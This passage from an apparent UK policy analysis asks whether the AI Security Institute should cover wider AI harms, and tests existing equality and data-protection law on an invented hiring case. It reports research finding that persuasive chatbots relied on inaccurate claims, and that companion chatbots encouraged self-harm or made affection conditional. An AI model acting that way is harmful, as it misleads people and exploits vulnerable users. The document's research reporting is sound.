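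The benefits algorithm also harms the woman's health indirectly. If an indirect death counts when hackers cause it, it should also count when a government department causes it by mistake. The cases differ in probability and timing. The attack endangers hundreds of seriously ill people on the same day, while most people who lose a benefit payment survive, however badly it affects them.

The cases differ more clearly in who could fix the problem. A developer can train a model to refuse to help hackers and to respond more carefully to someone in despair. The benefits algorithm is probably an ordinary scoring program that the department built or bought for the purpose, so no frontier developer could correct it. That is a good reason to give the job to a body other than AISI, but it rests on which systems AISI should cover, not on how much the woman suffers.

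### What safety engineers count as harm

Safety engineers faced this question long before chatbots. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe how their profession's idea of harm has widened. Engineers in transport, defence and manufacturing used to focus on death, injury and damage to property. Over the past two decades they have paid more attention to psychological harm, such as burnout among air traffic controllers and hospital staff, and more recently to environmental damage. AI has now created pressure to add discrimination, misinformation and sudden job losses.

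Even the traditional idea of safety covered accidents with a single victim. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The software failed to identify her correctly or predict her path, and investigators found that the human operator had failed to watch the road.

Engineers also used to separate safety, which dealt with accidents, from security, which dealt with attacks. Habli and McDermid think AI makes this distinction harder to maintain. If someone puts small stickers on a stop sign, for example, a self-driving car may misread it and crash. This is an attack, but a more reliable vision system might prevent both this crash and one caused by an innocent mistake.

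They compare several possible scopes for AI safety. The traditional scope would cover the car but leave out a health-screening system that works less well for patients with dark skin, which is a strange omission because a missed diagnosis can kill. The widest would cover every ethical, legal, social, political and economic harm, which might be more than engineers' current methods can handle. They prefer to keep physical, psychological and environmental harm at the centre and to include problems such as discrimination and misinformation where they contribute to those harms.

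This is a sensible compromise because it treats bias as a possible cause of death. Kyle's letter put bias outside AISI's focus, but a screening tool that misses cancer in Black patients threatens their lives. However, nearly every serious harm, including unemployment and losing a home, eventually contributes to somebody's ill health. Unless engineers also limit how indirect the connection can be, their compromise could become almost as wide as the option they reject.

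### The argument against limiting AI safety to catastrophe

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for the wide definition, under which AI safety includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI. They contrast this with the common use of the term to mean only, or mainly, preventing catastrophes from future systems.

They judge each definition by how well it explains why existing safety research belongs together and how well it helps people to reduce harm. On the first criterion, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on present models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. Researchers who study the two problems separately may miss what they have in common.

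Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways of organising safety research. A broad community would choose projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. A catastrophe-focused community would prioritise projects on future catastrophes, and policymakers would consult its experts only about those. An engineering community would aim to reduce every kind of harm, but only with methods that engineers recognise as their own. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that either the focus on catastrophes or the limit on methods would make researchers pass over some projects that would have prevented more harm. They also fear that companies could use the catastrophe-focused definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

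An obvious worry is that the broader community would neglect catastrophes. Its proponents answer that it would still choose work on catastrophes whenever that work was likely to prevent the most harm, and that such work would lose only its automatic priority. They also suspect that work on catastrophes will not prove to have more merit than other work, but they offer little support for this and published it before AISI's 2026 cyber tests.

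Their answer is logically sound, but the comparison unfairly favours the broad community. It assumes that researchers and funders can tell which projects will prevent the most harm, and if they could, no restriction would ever help. In practice, people tend to neglect disasters that have not happened yet, and a fixed priority is one way to correct for that. An institution can also have a narrower scope than its field. Medicine includes both cancer and broken legs, but a cancer hospital can reasonably decline to set bones. Their argument is a good reason to include experts on bias in discussions of AI safety, but it does not settle what AISI should test.

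Supporters of a broad AI law also want redress for people whom AI has already harmed, such as the woman in the benefits case, who wants her money back and an explanation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat accountability as mainly a matter of justice for such people, which is a different aim from preventing harm. Redress of this kind would mostly fall outside AI safety on any of these definitions, even their wide one, so Parliament would have to justify it on other grounds.

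### Whether smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

A more ambitious argument is that some of the wider harms are early stages of the catastrophe that supporters of the narrow focus fear. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes this case. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writers on AI have imagined what she calls a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. She thinks that an existential catastrophe could also be accumulative, happening in roughly these steps:

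1. Various AI systems cause separate problems, such as fraud, false news and job losses.
2. Each problem spreads through the institutions most closely connected with it.
3. The problems make one another worse. People who no longer trust the news, for instance, may ignore official advice in an economic crisis.
4. Society becomes less able to correct its mistakes.
5. A shock that it would once have survived brings down several vital systems together, and it cannot rebuild them.

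Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and deepfakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. An AI-driven cyber-attack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that distrust one another fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

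If she is right, a government cannot safely ignore surveillance or disinformation just because they kill nobody today. But she does not think every social harm has existential implications, so her argument would not cover a single mistaken benefits decision. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI and separate monitors for each sector that share what they find, rather than one body that handles everything. This is closer to a better-connected version of the present British arrangement than to a much wider AISI.

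She answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But those economies and supply chains largely recovered, which also supports the objection. The second objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would combine. She replies that this is a reason to look for warning signs and critical thresholds. That justifies more research, but it isn't evidence that the thresholds exist, and she leaves others to work out where they lie.

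Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that her account includes only feedback that makes things worse. He points out that people who lose their jobs can strike or vote for another government, and that politicians can restrict a technology that voters hate. This doesn't entirely reassure him, because he thinks conflict over AI could itself be one of the most serious disruptions. But he expects reversals and sudden changes of direction rather than a steady slide into collapse.

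He makes the same criticism of a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made governments and companies need them. Whether or not this is likely, loss of control fits the idea of a threat to life only loosely, because people could lose control of their institutions without an attack or an accident, and perhaps without anyone dying.

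Kasirzadeh's story has another weakness as an argument for a wider scope. The final shock is an enormous cyber-attack, which AISI's remit already covers. Preventing that attack would prevent this catastrophe even if nobody fixed the other problems. A different shock could still bring down a weakened society, so making society more resilient has some value. The argument is a good reason for AISI and the regulators to share information, but it is too speculative a basis for deciding which harms a law should cover.

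### How well AI persuades people

A hostile state that used AI to swing an election would threaten national security without injuring anybody. AISI has done some of the best research on non-physical harms like this. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

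On average, a model arguing for a position moved people 9.4 points further towards it than a control group moved. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by an estimated 26.5. A month after conversations with one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Tailoring the models' arguments to the person made them less than 1 point more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

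AI can now be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, the researchers coached the debaters and made one version of the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, and its advantage disappeared. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

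Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults and found that a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

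These experiments were large and assigned people at random, so they are strong evidence of what AI can do in a conversation, but they are much weaker evidence about elections. The researchers paid people to take part, whereas a voter at home can close the chat window. Signing a petition also takes very little effort. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 572 people decided how to divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Neither AI nor human advice changed what they decided. But giving advice is different from trying to persuade, and an experiment with groups of about 150 could easily miss a small effect.

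The AI Security Institute found that using a chatbot to research political issues improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. A model that may do no harm to democracy when it answers questions might do a good deal of harm when it is instructed to win votes.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

In AISI's survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used an app designed for companionship. A law on frontier developers could therefore cover much of this use.

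In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how such use affects people. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more businesslike. They then had 2,028 adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

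The warm versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the advantage had fallen to 4. People who used them nevertheless became more attached. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers found that 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They estimated that one extra person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm-model users also discussed their feelings and the cold-model users discussed politics.

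This pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction, and the month of conversations did little measurable damage. Warm models had no detectable effect on emotional health or loneliness. People who talked about personal problems ended the month in worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, but the difference was tiny (0.06 of a standard deviation). They were no worse off than people who talked to the AI only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. The results are still disappointing for anyone who hopes that chatbots will relieve loneliness.

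The trial is weaker evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion. AISI also monitored an online forum for users of Character.AI, a companion service, and found that posts rose to more than 30 times their usual rate during one outage. Many users described anxiety, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that told them they were needed and made affection conditional on their attention. These accounts come from people with unusually strong attachments, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

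They also don't show which came first. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Loneliness probably led that person to the chatbot, but relying on it could then have made the loneliness harder to escape.

Gausen, who works at AISI, argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that part of the problem is how companies train their models, because training on what people like in a single conversation may favour features that harm them over time. If so, the developer is better placed than the user to fix it.

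### Chatbots and suicide

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. DIGIT describes a Singapore study of 35,290 conversation excerpts from more than 10,000 users of Replika, another companion chatbot. The researchers found messages that encouraged self-harm, as well as verbal abuse and violations of privacy. This is good evidence that a companion product can respond dangerously, but it does not show how often that happens or what users did next.

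Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. A lawsuit can reveal exactly what a chatbot wrote to someone, but the claim that the chatbot caused the death remains an allegation until a court decides. They also cite research suggesting that AI companions can reduce suicidal thoughts in some users. The allegations and the research could both be true, since a chatbot might comfort many people and still seriously harm a few.

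Counting suicides among chatbot users would not show whether chatbots contribute to them. If 4% of adults talk to AI about their feelings every day, and they are no more likely than anyone else to kill themselves, they will still account for about 4% of adult suicides. They may well be at higher risk to begin with, because unhappy people have more reason to look for support. A trial would not settle the question either, because suicide kills only roughly 1 in 10,000 people a year in Britain. If a trial followed 2,000 people for a month, there would probably be no suicides among them even if chatbots doubled the risk.

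Nobody can reliably estimate how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. This uncertainty is a poor reason to wait, because a developer can make a chatbot stop encouraging self-harm with little downside for anyone. Ministers plan to deal with the problem through online safety law instead of AISI. That may be reasonable, but they cannot justify it by saying that the harm does not threaten life.

### Why a blurred boundary can still be useful

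Supporters of the present focus can accept all these hard cases and still keep the boundary. The law often draws lines whose exact position nobody could justify. English courts generally try 17-year-olds in a youth court and 18-year-olds in an adult court, although people don't suddenly mature at 18. Assessing each defendant's maturity would be slower and probably less fair.

AISI needs some boundary for similar reasons. It has to decide whom to hire and which requests to turn down, and Habli and McDermid's worry that safety engineers will be overwhelmed also applies to its staff. A new pathogen clearly belongs on its list of risks and a faulty benefits calculation probably does not. Both judgements hold even though it is unclear whether companion chatbots belong there.

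But a court can't check whether an AI risk is "serious" the way it can check a date of birth. This matters little while AISI only does research, because it can take on a borderline project without penalising anybody. A law with fines would need a clearer definition, since companies must know in advance whether it applies to them.

The age rule is also tolerable because a 17-year-old who just misses the adult court still gets a trial in a youth court. A rough boundary around AISI's work is just as tolerable if someone competent deals with the harms that fall outside it. The woman who lost her benefits would need an official or tribunal with the power to find out what the algorithm did and restore her payments before she gets into serious trouble.

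## Whether existing laws and regulators already deal with the wider harms

According to ministers, competent people already deal with the harms outside AISI's remit. Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) in February 2026 that the same laws apply whether an organisation uses AI or a much older statistical method. If an employer unlawfully turns women away, it makes no difference whether a manager or a language model sorted the applications. He is right, but the case for keeping AISI's focus narrow depends on people being able to use those laws in practice.

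### Who covers what

No single law or regulator covers all the wider harms. The two regulators mentioned most often are the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

| Law | Who has to obey it | Who can act on a breach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010 | Employers, service providers and public bodies in Great Britain | EHRC, tribunals and courts | Unfairness unrelated to sex, race, age, disability or another protected characteristic |
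| Data protection law | Almost any organisation that uses personal data | ICO and courts | Harm that involves no personal data |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Public bodies | Courts and, with weaker powers, the EHRC | Most private companies |
| Employment law | Employers | Tribunals | Most complaints from people who never got the job, apart from discrimination |
| Consumer law | Businesses that sell to the public | Competition and Markets Authority, trading standards officers and courts | Decisions about workers and benefit claimants |
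| Financial services rules | Banks, insurers and other authorised firms | Financial Conduct Authority and Financial Ombudsman Service | Businesses in other sectors |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Social media, search and pornography services | Ofcom | Most legal content that adults see and, for now, many chatbots |

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Human Rights Act applies to public bodies but not private ones, although other laws protect some of the same rights against companies. A prisoner can therefore use the Act to challenge the prison service's software, but a job applicant cannot use it to challenge a supermarket whose software rejected them.

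People's options after a bad decision also depend on the sector. A customer whose bank treats them unfairly can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order compensation, but job applicants have no ombudsman.

The committee asked Andrew Breeze, who works on online safety at Ofcom, whether anything fell outside every regulator's remit, and he could not immediately think of anything. Later in the session he described an example, AI-generated falsehoods that are legal and do not harm children. Ofcom has no power over these, and he knew of no other British body that did. Parliament deliberately left such falsehoods out of the Online Safety Act, so people who worry about censorship will not see this as a gap.

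A large advantage of laws that apply to any technology is that nobody has to prove a system counts as AI. When the committee asked Narayan about the benefits department's biased fraud software, he could not remember whether it was an AI model or a simple regression, but the Equality Act applies either way. Stephenson gave another example from the tax authority, HMRC, which had tried to identify parents who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it flagged, the parents had not left permanently. Part of the problem was the travel data, because some people had come home across the Irish land border and others had never taken their flight. A law confined to "AI" might not have covered this at all.

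### The new rules on automated decisions

Until February 2026, an organisation could let software alone make a decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone only if that person had explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary, or another law allowed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed most of that restriction. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the change took effect on 5 February and does not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

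The organisation now has to provide four safeguards:

- tell the person about the decision
- let them put their side
- let them ask for a human to intervene
- let them contest the result

According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the old restriction now applies only to decisions based at least partly on "special category" data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion. Sex and age are not special category data, so the restriction does not protect a woman if software scores her lower because of her sex.

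Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the JCHR, called the change deregulation, and Narayan replied that it had not removed any rights. People still have the right to challenge a decision. But organisations used to need a particular justification before automating it, and now it is mostly up to the person affected to object. The EU has moved the other way. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the EU's highest court confirmed in 2025 that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic behind an automated decision.

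The British safeguards apply only if software makes the decision without meaningful human involvement, so their scope depends on what counts as meaningful. Lord Murray of Blidworth asked Narayan how anyone monitored the safeguards in practice. Narayan did not know and offered to write to the committee. The ICO has since published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on how organisations can tell whether the rules apply to them.

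### A woman applies for a job

The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) was not persuaded that existing law is enough, and its September report called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". The committee identified problems with hidden use of AI, unexplained results and contracts that pass liability to deployers. It also found that no single body coordinates the regulators.

An invented case helps show how much each of these problems matters. A large retailer advertises ten manager jobs, and 1,000 people who meet the requirements apply, half of them women. The scale is realistic, since the ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Software scores the CVs and passes the top 250 to a recruiter. It passes 150 of the men (30%) and 100 of the women (20%). The women are as well qualified as the men, but the software marks people down for gaps in their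 employment, and more of the women have taken time off to look after children. Anna is one of the 400 women the software rejects.

Anna's rejection email doesn't mention software. The retailer has to tell her if software alone rejected her. Nobody reads 750 of the CVs, but the retailer believes that its recruiter makes the decisions, because she reads the other 250 and chooses whom to interview.

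For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment. Many of these employers did not realise it, so they had not put the safeguards in place. Most of the privacy notices that the ICO read were too vague, and some employers just referred applicants to another company's policy. The employers had volunteered to take part, so other employers may well be doing worse.

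The ICO thought that the use of a tool would at least be obvious to candidates. This is plausible for a psychometric game, but much less so for software that scores a CV. The JCHR is right to complain about hidden use, though it happens partly because employers are not obeying the law.

Some screening also falls outside the rules on automated decisions. The ICO does not treat a simple yes-or-no question about a required qualification or skill as a decision, because the software only applies a fixed rule. If the retailer had asked applicants whether they had five years of unbroken experience, it might have excluded even more women without triggering any of the four safeguards, although the Equality Act would still have applied.

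**Getting evidence.** If Anna suspects the software is biased against women and asks the retailer for her personal data, she may learn that she scored 61 out of 100. Her score alone proves nothing, because she needs to know how the software treated men and women overall. Even results for 20 men and 20 women would not help much. If 6 of the men and 4 of the women passed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big more than half the time. If 150 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women passed, chance would produce a gap at least that big less than once in 1,000 times.

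Only the retailer can make that comparison, and it may never have tried. The ICO found that a few employers regularly reviewed their results for bias but many had not fully assessed whether their tools were fair. Until Parliament abolished the procedure in 2014, Anna could have sent the retailer a statutory questionnaire, and a tribunal could have treated a refusal to answer as evidence against the retailer. She can still ask questions informally. A tribunal can also order the retailer to disclose documents, but only once she has brought a claim, which she would have to do largely on suspicion.

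The regulators are in a much better position. Stephenson said the EHRC can examine the data behind a system that may be discriminating. William Malcolm, an executive director of the ICO, said new powers would let it compel witnesses and demand technical reports at the company's expense. But neither can investigate every employer, and Anna cannot make them investigate hers.

Her best claim is for indirect discrimination under the Equality Act. This happens when an employer applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and the employer cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Saving the recruiter's time is a legitimate aim, but the retailer would struggle to justify penalising career gaps if they had little to do with how well people managed a shop.

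Opacity is less of an obstacle here than the JCHR's report might suggest. In 2017 the Supreme Court considered a Home Office promotion test that older and minority ethnic staff failed more often than their colleagues. Nobody knew why, and the judges ruled that the staff didn't have to explain the gap. If Anna could show a difference in results, she wouldn't have to explain how the software worked either.

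*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes a "reverse burden of proof", under which the organisation would have to show that its system had not discriminated. The Equality Act already shifts the burden in part, because the employer has to disprove discrimination once a claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer it. A full reversal would help Anna, but giving her the pass rates would also help and would be fairer to employers whose tools work properly.

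She could also complain under data protection law. A new statutory scheme for handling such complaints began on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. If the retailer rejects her complaint, she can take it to the ICO. The ICO can fine an organisation or order it to change its practices, but it can't award compensation, so she would have to go to court for that.

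A tribunal claim has to start within months of the decision. If Anna learns about the software a year later, she will have to persuade the tribunal to make an exception.

Getting a remedy from an employment tribunal is slow. Unresolved individual claims rose by 55% in the year to March 2026, to 64,000 (Scottish Legal News, *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*), and had reached about 70,000 by the end of June (EconoTimes, *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings*, 2026).

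Any compensation Anna wins may not be worth the wait. With ten jobs for 250 people, each had a 4% chance on average. If missing the job cost Anna £30,000, a 4% chance of getting it was worth £1,200. A tribunal wouldn't use exactly this calculation and could add something for injury to her feelings, but the total might still be less than a lawyer's bill.

Other claimants do much better. In November 2026 a tribunal ordered an NHS trust to pay more than £101,000 to Usman Butt, a surgeon, for race discrimination when he applied for a senior management post. Business Quarter's *Discrimination ruling exposes recruitment process failures* (2026) lists failures in the interview assessment, the appointment decision and the trust's handling of his grievance. The case is evidence that British discrimination law can be effective. However, Butt had reached an interview, and the tribunal could examine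 the decisions people had made about him, whereas Anna was one of 750 people whom nobody had looked at.

Even if she wins, the other women may gain nothing. A fair tool would have passed 125 men and 125 women, so the faulty one kept 25 women off the recruiter's list. Since 2015, tribunals have been able to recommend changes only for the benefit of the person who brought the claim. A sensible retailer would replace the software anyway, but the tribunal could not make it do so to protect the next 1,000 applicants.

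### If the fault is in a foreign model

Now suppose the retailer's software has no rule about career gaps. A small British supplier built it on an American general-purpose model, and the model gives slightly lower scores to CVs that suggest the applicant is a woman. Nobody intended this, and the retailer cannot see it.

Anna's claim against the retailer hardly changes. The government told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs", so she does not have to sue a company in California, which is a strength of the present law.

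It is harder to get the fault corrected. Neither the retailer nor the supplier can retrain the model, and the developer may not know that anyone is using it to rank shop managers. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* points out that nobody can see the entire supply chain. Malcolm told MPs that it can be hard to tell where in the chain a decision is made, or even whether it is made in Britain.

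Contracts mostly determine who ends up paying. Suppose a tribunal awards Anna £10,000. Under its contract with the retailer, the supplier is liable for at most £2,000, and the developer's terms exclude such claims. The retailer pays £8,000, the supplier pays £2,000 and the developer pays nothing, although only the developer could have fixed the model. Such limits appear to be normal. National Law Review cites a study in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, though this seems to be an American figure.

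The JCHR was therefore right that contracts can leave the cost with a company that cannot fix the fault. But the retailer could have compared the software's results for men and women before relying on it, and the risk of having to pay gives it a reason to do so. The committee's argument is stronger for a small council or charity, which can neither test the product properly nor negotiate with the company that sells it.

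The retailer or Anna could try to sue the developer without relying on a contract. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published an opinion on how the private law of England and Wales applies to accidental harm from AI. It concluded that existing law can largely deal with such harm without special rules on AI liability, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The opinion is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier opinions on other technologies.

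Much of the opinion is reassuring for developers. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that they will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. By 2026 a developer could hardly call bias in hiring unforeseeable. But Pinsent Masons, drawing on the taskforce's work, notes that negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses unless they had a "special relationship" with the company responsible. That would be an obstacle for Anna, who had no dealings with the developer.

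Product liability wouldn't help Anna either. Stevens & Bolton explain that a company is strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness, only if the AI is part of a physical product that causes death, injury or damage to property. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the Law Commission intends to review this legislation, including how it treats software. That might help someone injured by a faulty medical app, but it wouldn't help Anna unless the law also began to cover lost jobs.

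The taskforce and the JCHR can both be right, because English judges may well be able to work out who should pay in Anna's dispute, even though she could never afford to bring it to court.

A US lawsuit is testing a more direct approach. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software. He argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent and is itself responsible for discrimination. In May 2025 a court allowed the case to proceed nationwide on behalf of applicants over 40. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that a judge has since refused to dismiss claims against the company, though Workday has not lost the case. Britain's Equality Act also applies to agents and to people who knowingly help an employer to discriminate, but a company that only supplied the underlying model would probably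 not fall into either group.

### Who checks a tool before anyone uses it

None of the three regulators that gave evidence in February can refuse permission for a new AI product. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but the ICO has no veto. Chakrabarti contrasted this with medicines, which need prior approval.

Narayan thought AI was more like the internet. He said regulators mostly enforce the law after a product's release, while AISI assesses models and works with developers beforehand. That division is reasonable for cyber-attacks, but it doesn't help Anna, because bias is outside AISI's focus.

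The regulators gave stronger evidence of coordination than the JCHR's conclusion suggests. Ofcom and the ICO share an office and talk regularly, and they have worked with the EHRC on fairness in AI. It is less clear that anyone has an overall view of the gaps in AI regulation. When Chi Onwurah asked Narayan about a review of those gaps, which a Commons committee had requested in 2023, he replied that he had not seen "a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" His department had found one gap, in the rules for chatbots, and acted on it, but he could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for others. Ministers were therefore relying on existing law without a single review of what it missed.

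The treaty the JCHR wants the government to implement may not change much. All three regulators thought it mainly brings together existing human rights standards, and Malcolm said it would not materially alter the ICO's powers. Narayan left open whether it would create new duties for private companies.

### Where existing law has worked

Ministers and regulators can point to several successes, and not all of them are small:

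- In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force had breached the right to privacy, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased.
- In 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 leisure centre workers to record their attendance.
- The EHRC supported a Black Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. He received a settlement in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on whether Uber had discriminated.

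None of these cases needed an AI Act. The first relied on the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and data protection law, and the ICO stopped an intrusive system without first proving that it was biased. These cases are good evidence that existing law can deal with serious misuse of AI by a police force or a large company.

In all three cases, though, the people affected knew that a machine was involved. Police had put cameras in the street, the leisure centre staff had to scan themselves, and the driver's phone rejected his face scan. The driver still did not know whom to complain to, and Stephenson said he could not have afforded the case without the EHRC's support. Enforcement seems to work best when the technology is visible and somebody else pays the lawyers, and Anna has neither advantage.

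The ICO's recruitment project is the closest thing to enforcement on behalf of job applicants. The ICO published its findings in March 2026 and asked businesses to review their automated hiring (ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026)). MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) says the ICO "ordered" some employers to change their practices, with 16 companies acting on its recommendations. "Ordered" is probably too strong, since the ICO describes the project as voluntary engagement and not an investigation. The project may have improved how those companies treat thousands of applicants, which is more than most tribunal cases achieve. But the ICO did not examine which applicants got through, so nobody knows whether any of the companies' tools discriminated.

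When asked about a single AI regulator, Stephenson said that AI is "not one thing" and that she wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first. She thought healthcare was well regulated and social security was not. Regulators have an interest in keeping their powers, but her distinction is useful. Specialist regulators check a hospital patient's care and equipment, whereas a benefit claimant who is harmed by a mistake depends much more on the department that made it.

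### What needs a new law

Several of the failures in Anna's case come from not enforcing existing law. The retailer already has to tell her about a solely automated decision and give her a way to contest it. The ICO could investigate a sample of employers instead of interviewing volunteers, and its new powers should make this easier. Stephenson said the EHRC's main difficulty with biased systems was a lack of capacity rather than powers, so another statute would do little for it without more money. Ministers could order the missing review of gaps immediately.

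Other failures would remain even if every employer obeyed the law. Four changes would deal with most of them:

- **Disclosure:** organisations would have to tell people when software played a significant part in a serious decision, even if a person was also involved.
- **Evidence:** large employers that screen applicants with software would have to record the results by sex, race, age and disability, and show them to the EHRC or to anyone with a credible complaint.
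- **Remedies:** a tribunal that found a system discriminatory could order the employer to correct it or stop using it for everybody.
- **Supply chains:** suppliers and developers would have to give buyers relevant test results, and could not use a contract to escape liability for faults that only they can fix.

The second change would probably help Anna most, because her legal claim is fairly good once she has the figures. It would cost employers something, and some applicants would refuse to state their race or disability. Disclosure alone could easily end up being ignored, like cookie notices.

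Parliament could make the first three changes by amending the Equality Act and data protection law, without defining AI. This supports ministers' view that a general AI Act is unnecessary for many of the wider harms, but it does not support leaving the law as it is.

The rules on supply chains are harder to fit into existing law, which mostly applies to the organisation that made the decision. They are also the best reason in this case for legislation aimed at AI developers. Britain might struggle to force a developer with no business in the country to provide its test results, but a refusal would at least give the retailer a good reason to buy from somebody else.

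## Whether a wider scope would weaken work on severe risks

Giving Anna better rights would not be worth it if it left fewer people watching for engineered pandemics. Supporters of the present focus fear this kind of trade-off for different reasons. Some think the public and ministers would overlook the worst dangers. Others worry about money and scarce staff, about whether AI companies would keep showing AISI their unreleased models, or about whether any law could win enough political support. The effect on severe risks also depends on who takes on the extra work. If ministers told AISI to test for bias as well, it could have less time for pathogens. More inspectors at the EHRC would cost AISI nothing unless the Treasury took the money from AISI's budget.

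### Attention

Some people have made the reverse argument, that concern about catastrophe distracts from everyday harms. In 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that fears about human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts. The peers accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Their complaint is now dated, because AISI works on two of the immediate dangers they listed, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse material.

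Both arguments are based on the assumption that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

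One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

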